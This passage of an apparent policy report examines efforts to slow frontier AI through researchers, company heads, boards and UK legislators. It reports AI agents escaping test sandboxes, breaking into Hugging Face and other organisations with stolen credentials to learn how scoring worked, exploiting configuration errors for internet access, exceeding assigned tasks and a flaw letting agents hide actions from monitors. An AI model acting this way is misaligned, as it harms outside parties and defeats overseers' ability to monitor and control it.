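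Researchers' views on slowing down are less clear. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, puts the share who would slow or stop that development at more than half. In a sample this small, a few dozen different respondents could have reversed the result.

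### What conversation achieves

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, tried something close to what Riggs had in mind, interviewing 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI and putting the main arguments to them. The researchers were split on whether the arguments were sound. When Gates followed up some months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

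That is a good result for a single conversation. At the same rate, talking to 1,000 researchers would lead 150 to do something new. But Gates had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate how much they changed their minds to please an interviewer. "Something new" could also mean reading a few papers, a much smaller step than changing jobs.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had much less success with people who had already made up their minds. He considers human extinction the most likely result of building superhuman AI. He estimates that he spent about 100 hours, and perhaps 200, trying to reach agreement with Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and took the danger seriously but was more hopeful about solving it. He spent roughly another 100 hours on four people at Open Philanthropy. He tried open argument, discussion with a facilitator and written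 debate, and none of these made much difference. He concluded that you can convince plenty of people but can't choose which ones.

That is discouraging for anyone who starts with a list of people to persuade, but it may be less so for outreach to capabilities researchers. Soares and Christiano had both thought about the subject for years and had already settled the easy questions, while many of the people Gates interviewed were new to it.

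Christiano later became more alarmed. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By then AI had advanced for several years, and agents at OpenAI had broken into the company Hugging Face that July. Events like these may persuade people who were not persuaded by argument. One reply to the 2022 proposal recommended preparing for such moments, when researchers would be more willing to listen.

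Public events reach more people at once, but often those people are already worried, so an advocate who wants to reach sceptics has to approach them directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. That is about three times the average among the researchers in the 2023 survey.

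### Making concern visible

Private worry has little effect on a field if everyone expects their colleagues to laugh at it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tried to solve this problem with the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

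The organisers wrote that experts could find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many shared them. Common knowledge means that people hold a view and know that others hold it too. A young researcher who sees Hinton's name on the list learns that raising the subject won't make her look foolish. A minister's adviser can use the same list to quickly answer the claim that no serious scientist shares these concerns.

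The sentence was short enough for people to sign even if they disagreed about how large the risk was or what to do about it. But it committed them to nothing, and the company heads who signed it went on building more capable models. The 1,300 computer scientists who called for a slowdown in 2026 asked for much more.

Some researchers reject the claim that AI could cause extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. She thinks predictions of extinction are too vague to disprove. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, objects to the scenario in which AI designs a deadly virus. The order, temperature and environment all have to be right,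 he says, and if making a virus were as easy as the scenario assumes, designing drugs would be easy too.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. People who take this view have heard the argument for extinction risk, so repeating it is unlikely to help. Xing might respond to evidence about what AI systems can do in a laboratory. O'Donovan's objection is partly about priorities, so an advocate might do better to propose measures that would also help with present harms, such as independent testing of models.

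### When researchers leave

If persuaded researchers resign, the effect on AI progress depends on how well their employers can replace them. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 researchers leave and their employers replace half of them with equally good people, which leaves 850. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, it slows by 15%, and what used to take a year takes about 14 months.

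Two months is a modest delay for persuading nearly a third of the field to quit. If employers replaced everyone who quit, there would be no lasting delay. The example may understate the effect, because the best researchers are hard to replace and the 300 who left could work on safety. But the remaining researchers would share the same computer chips among fewer people. If a shortage of chips had been limiting their progress, losing 150 colleagues might slow them by much less than 15%.

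The larger problem for this strategy is that AI systems have begun to do some of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share, so the figure needs independent checking. Claude's share of the progress may also differ from its share of the work.

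A rough calculation still shows why the trend matters. If AI does 26% of the research regardless of who resigns, and people do the rest, losing 15% of the people cuts output by about 11%, so a year's progress takes thirteen and a half months. If AI did 80%, the same departures would cut output by 3% and add less than two weeks. In practice, departures would also affect the AI's work, since somebody has to supervise it, but a company might respond to resignations by automating faster.

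Automation could increase the influence of the few researchers who still direct the work. If ten people and their AI systems replace a department, an advocate has only ten people to convince. But outsiders may not know who those people are or what they are building. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would speed up progress out of public view and concentrate power. Persuading researchers is therefore likely to achieve the most while companies still need large numbers of them.

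### Why worried researchers stay

Convincing researchers of the danger does not reliably make them leave. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He said this after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. In a video interview reported by SMARTmania, he said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

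A researcher who worries about AI risk has a reason to stay at a company building AI if they expect that their replacement might worry less. Safety researchers also have a reason to join, because frontier developers have the most capable models to study and the chips to run experiments on them. Researchers who think someone will build superintelligence soon may decide they would be most useful inside the company most likely to build it.

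This reasoning can be sincere and still make the danger worse. Some safety research also makes AI more useful, and therefore more profitable. Christiano helped develop a way of training AI on human feedback, which companies later used to turn language models into popular chatbots. Careful, respected staff can also make an employer look more responsible than it is. People who depend on a salary or shares from the company have a personal reason to believe the argument for staying. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind acknowledged this conflict in the same series of interviews, telling viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

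Others reached the opposite conclusion. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Alex Turner, whose job at Google DeepMind was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June 2026 (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the interviews, found its subjects through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented among them. The interviews explain why some people stay or leave, but a sample like this can't show which choice is more common.

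Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. He told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how much they need their rivals' agreement before slowing down, and that a company could stop on its own.

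## Company heads, boards and staff: who can slow a frontier developer

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so because a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and the investors had no vote. The directors had a duty to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard of the decision only shortly before the public did.

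Over the weekend investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. By Tuesday night OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

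OpenAI's board needed only four votes to dismiss Altman, but running the company without him would have required several hundred employees to stay and the main investor not to offer them all jobs. The directors had formal control of OpenAI but could not use it against the employees and the investor at once.

Altman's dismissal is limited evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him, and that worries about safety or the speed of development had not caused their decision. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. A board that could show employees evidence of a danger might keep more of them on its side.

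### Who can stop a training run

At each of the main American developers, one or two people can order a training run to stop.

| Developer | Who can order a stop | Who can overrule or replace them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose |
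| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, or Sundar Pichai as head of the parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's board, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold about half the shareholder votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody, since he holds most of the shareholder votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody, since he controls the company |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most unusual of these arrangements. Its few trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they can choose directors without thinking about the share price. But they cannot order a pause themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to order one, and those directors would need the staff to go along. Under the terms Anthropic set in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

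Chip suppliers could slow a developer, but not immediately. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so either could hold back a developer's future models by refusing to sell, though the developer could still train on the chips it already had. A cloud company could cut off a customer at once if it was prepared to break a contract and lose the income. Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, which gives them two reasons not to cut it off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the latest fears about AI, saying in September 2026 that the cybersecurity industry had stirred them up, as Sanger and Volz reported.

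Investors have even less influence over a company that has already raised the money. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a public share offering on 19 November 2026, the largest such offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

An advocate has to convince one or two people to slow down one American developer, and about six to slow down all five. These are some of the smallest groups of decision-makers in AI policy, and several of their members said publicly long before 2026 that AI could be catastrophic.

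### A dropped pledge and a break-in

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It offered few specifics beyond citing arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model.

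The following month, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and they were supposed to have no contact with the outside world. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

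The incident did little economic damage, but other developers disclosed similar incidents over the next two months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a test setup mistake left it with internet access. Google disclosed three break-ins from May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

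After the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the call for a slowdown that echoed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. More than 1,100 had signed it when it appeared. They wanted to change what their chief executives did. Unlike the OpenAI employees who organised to bring back their chief executive in 2023, they didn't threaten to leave, so their employers could ignore them more easily.

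The first pauses were short and partial. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both companies were fixing the conditions under which agents had escaped, and neither stopped developing new models altogether.

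### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to slow the rate at which their models improve. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

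He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one that didn't need anyone else's agreement.

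Amodei also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can see what goes wrong in current models.

Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. He added that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk replied "Dario is right", but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but wouldn't address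 Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported the proposal. Zuckerberg did not support it. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

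Four of the people in the table who can order a stop had publicly backed the idea within days, though Musk's version was much weaker than Amodei's. They gave up little by supporting it at that point, and only Amodei and Altman had promised to do anything.

OpenAI then stopped twice more. On 20 September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its own researchers had raised concerns about the model, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. A release can bring in a lot of revenue, so shelving the model was a larger sacrifice than a few days without training.

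### Which pauses and promises held

The September training pause lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. By then, it had blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its live systems, but the two nonprofits had not verified this.

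Anthropic has partly kept its promise about evaluators. It reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October, and that METR will publish its assessments of risk. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. It had already brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The announcement also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

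In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised. Even a company with good intentions has trade secrets, he writes, and protecting them makes real access expensive and annoying. For example, METR published a study on 5 November of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic had let METR see unreleased test results and interview researchers, but it redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a guide to going faster. This is a fair reason, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's main finding largely on trust.

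METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was still doing the study.

Anthropic then slowed down a little. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until January. It would use the six weeks or more to protect the model from theft and to work on alignment, making a model's aims match what people want. It had moved dozens of employees to security and safety work and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he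 was not satisfied with progress by January.

The delay is small compared with the speed-up that METR found. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, rather than postponing one stage of one model, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year, working twice as fast as before, as it used to make in 92. Six weeks may still be useful if the company spends them on problems it would otherwise have tackled after training, when the model was already in use.

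### What moved them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic. He had accepted the basic argument that AI was dangerous for ten years when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The change between February and September was new evidence that the danger was close, some of it from inside Anthropic.

The incidents are the most likely cause of the pauses. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, each time after its agents had escaped, and resumed once its engineers had repaired specific faults. The incidents do less to explain Anthropic's November delay, which Amodei described as an attempt to hold the company to a higher standard. But he might not have arrived at that standard without the summer's events.

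Staff were probably important too, though their influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents they were reacting to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of professing concern while racing ahead. Amodei published his essay days later. The timing suggests that Coxon's accusation may have prompted the essay, but a 3,800-word proposal that commits a company to new inspectors probably took longer than a few days to prepare.

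Employees also influence company heads by choosing where to work. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits value. Still, an advocate who persuades a talented researcher can also influence the companies that researcher turns down.

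Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but there is little evidence for it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. Neither Altman nor Amodei has named this as a reason to slow down, though a company that expects to be sued would be unwise to say so. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law. He thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every safety regulation.

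Outside advocates hardly appear in this account. The people who reached the company heads were employees, evaluators the companies invited in, and other chief executives. An advocate who has no meeting with a company head may do better to make a case that an employee can repeat at work.

### A convinced company that stops alone

Most company heads who fear AI say they build it because less careful people would overtake them if they stopped. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones.

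Suppose the leading company is three months ahead, every company progresses at the same speed, and the leader stops for six months. Its nearest rival catches up after three months and keeps going, so the leader is three months behind when it restarts. The pause delays progress in the world's most capable model by only three months. If the second-place company had stopped instead, there would have been no delay. On these assumptions, a company acting alone can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead.

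The assumptions may be too pessimistic. Rivals learn from the leader's products and papers, so they might slow down when it stops. They might also copy its restraint. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and Altman's promise to let evaluators in, which followed Anthropic's almost at once, is a small success. Amodei admits that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that getting into the lead speeds up the whole field.

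Company heads may also exaggerate what a short stop would cost them. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, so a company can announce a delay without its share price collapsing. One day's trading can't show why the price rose, though, and investors might react differently to a six-month delay.

A joint pause would give more time. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the heads of those two companies could agree to delay the frontier by the length of their lead over the third company. If all the American companies paused together, they would have 6 to 12 months before the Chinese companies caught up. Amodei wants longer, a year or two, which helps explain why he also wants to restrict China's access to chips and why his third step is an international agreement. thezvi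 thinks Amodei underestimates the American lead, and doubts that a Chinese company that caught up would push the frontier much further.

Competitors who agree to slow down may also break the law. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a promise by five companies to postpone new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Department of Justice can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a particular agreement, but customers and competitors could still sue. A waiver written into law would give more protection. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under voluntary agreements that the president has sponsored. Relying on it would require the president's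 consent for a deal that otherwise needs only a few chief executives.

Each company would also have to know that the others were keeping their word. In Grace's game, a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it has been making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It also says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Outside evaluators in every company could assure each one that the others were complying, which makes them more important to a joint pause than they might seem.

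On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced his delay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

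OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* pieces, where the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of *p*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the pieces).

If a model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives each piece a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that no developer may go below without further safeguards.

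The measure is attractive because it gives a single number, but companies can compute it on different texts and split them into pieces differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed the idea on 22 November, concedes that it is hard to compare between developers. The measure also misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step before it answers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

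Amodei proposes a law that would let public agencies, or organisations they license, test models and block the training or release of those that lack adequate safeguards. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warns against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. A law solves the race among American companies more completely than a promise does, because it also binds companies whose heads are unconvinced. But passing a federal statute requires convincing hundreds of people instead of a handful, and it could take too long to avert the danger. Amodei therefore wants companies to agree on standards while they wait for a law.

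Even he does not want to stop. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would support a pause if other leading developers joined. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that covered everyone. If he would not, he has reasons to continue besides the race, and an agreement with China would not be enough to change his mind.

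### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many people suspect that company heads talk about catastrophe because it helps them. A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, which is useful to a company selling shares. Strict rules may also be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. When Anthropic raised a possible pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation to bring about onerous regulation.

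Sceptics can point to Anthropic's conduct. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has listed examples, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They include the dropped pledge, $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. That position is better for anyone who wants strict rules, but he took it after the draft had leaked and drawn criticism.

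Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or friends. The company had supported California's law on frontier AI, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies and quarrelled with the US defence department. thezvi accepts that these decisions hurt the company, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

The warnings do not depend on Amodei's sincerity. Many people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price have the same concern, including a large proportion of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. The attack on Hugging Face was also real, whatever OpenAI or Anthropic might gain from discussing it.

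Self-interest matters more when company heads propose remedies. A chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rule that harms his company least. OpenAI's thresholds use a measure that its researchers favour, and a limit on the pace of progress might suit whoever is ahead when it takes effect. There is less room for this when outsiders can check the requirements, for example through evaluators who publish their findings or can block a model. The company heads have so far accepted such checks mainly on their own terms. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Huang signed a White House accord on outside auditors in September, but it is voluntary, and in December it was still unclear how much oversight they would accept, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

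## The UK Parliament: briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has published the fullest record of any effort to brief legislators directly about AI risk. It had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it began meeting them in September 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 had publicly supported its campaign.

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff write policies to stop the development of superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone involved in making or shaping law, and ask each of them to take a public position. The plan also covers ministers, civil servants and journalists, but in Britain the group has focused mostly on legislators.

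Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, thinks the main obstacle is that most legislators have never heard the case that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that many need little persuading once they hear it. He criticises AI policy groups that tone down their message to sound respectable, because he thinks they are solving the wrong problem.

Legislators know little about AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met in her first months as a policy adviser at ControlAI were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House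 of Lords have none.

### How a briefing works

García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to others without an introduction, and more of them accepted than she expected. If nobody answered, she kept writing. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked her for it, because a busy office may want a meeting but lose the email. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleague might be interested, and to request an introduction if she had trouble reaching that person.

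Before a meeting, García Martínez looked up the legislator's speeches in Hansard, the official record of debates. The briefing took about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. She recommends opening with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, because its list of signatories shows that experts have already said AI could cause human extinction. Without it, an adviser has to prove that claim to a stranger. Some legislators suspected that the company heads on the list were only trying to attract investors. She would reply that academics had signed too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

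She explained the problem only after that. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a modern AI system picks up its abilities from large amounts of data, and even its developers understand little of what goes on inside it. Many parliamentarians had assumed that if an AI system deceived its users or resisted shutdown, someone had programmed it to. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them. She also kept the arguments simple enough for a legislator to repeat to a constituent.

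Some beliefs only came out in conversation. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from developing a system with unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for". But a board may not be able to. OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive in November 2023, but he was reinstated within a week and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

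García Martínez also brought newspaper articles, which legislators often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. Even these direct briefings therefore relied partly on public opinion, because legislators pay more attention to an issue if they think voters care about it.

Each briefing included a clear request to support ControlAI's campaign statement. The statement repeats the experts' warning about extinction, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful AI systems. When ControlAI showed the text to several MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. They were wrong, which is good evidence for Alfour's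 view that advocates tone down their message unnecessarily.

The statement asks for less than ControlAI wants, though. Labour had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep that promise. The text doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence, so a legislator could sign it and still vote against one.

### How far one adviser can get

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had given public support. In a later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. In early 2026 ControlAI had more than 110 supporters.

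She therefore gave about eight introductory briefings a month. The House of Commons has 650 MPs, so at that rate:

one adviser: 650 ÷ 8 ≈ 81 months, or nearly seven years

five advisers: 650 ÷ 40 ≈ 16 months.

A Parliament lasts at most five years, so an election would replace many legislators before a lone adviser could brief them all. Five advisers could finish in time, and their salaries would be cheap compared with political campaigns.

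Only 42% of the briefings were for MPs, about three a month. The rest were for members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. With the same mix, one adviser would take more than 16 years to brief every MP, and five would take more than three. But one person can meet more than eight lawmakers a month. A ControlAI employee in Canada met 100 in about nine months, or eleven a month.

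Finding the time to brief every MP is easier than winning a majority. A majority of the 650 MPs is 326, but about 320 is enough in practice because the Speaker and deputy speakers don't vote and Sinn Féin's MPs don't take their seats. If one in three MPs agreed, ControlAI would have 217 supporters, about 103 short. By May 2026 the group reported that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Even that rate would produce only 315 supporters.

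These totals are probably too high because people choose whether to accept a meeting, and an MP who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense is more likely to ignore the email. García Martínez's figures are based on about 59 MPs, or 9% of the Commons, and the other 91% probably include most of the hardest to convince.

On the other hand, later recruits may find it easier to sign because they can see who has already signed. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After that the number grew steadily with each briefing, and at around 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing colleagues. This is cue-taking, and the totals for 2025 fit her description. One in three of the first 70 would be about 24 supporters in May, and ControlAI passed 100 around December, an average of about eleven new supporters a month.

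Growth then slowed to about five supporters a month, with ControlAI gaining about 25 between December and early May. García Martínez still wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster. She may have meant speeches and press coverage. By then her colleagues were also working on debates and amendments, which may have left less time for signatures. They may also have already reached the most willing people.

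### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author evaluated ControlAI's campaign on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. They compared it with eight British campaigns on how many politicians each had recruited, how much time and how many staff this took, and what advantages each campaign started with. They concluded that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and that giving the group more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

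The two evaluators are not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The evaluators disclose all this and invite criticism.

The figures look less favourable to ControlAI when only MPs are counted. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and could not vote on a bill at Westminster. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 47 were MPs. Three of the eight campaigns also have usable figures for MPs.

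| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | About 47 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

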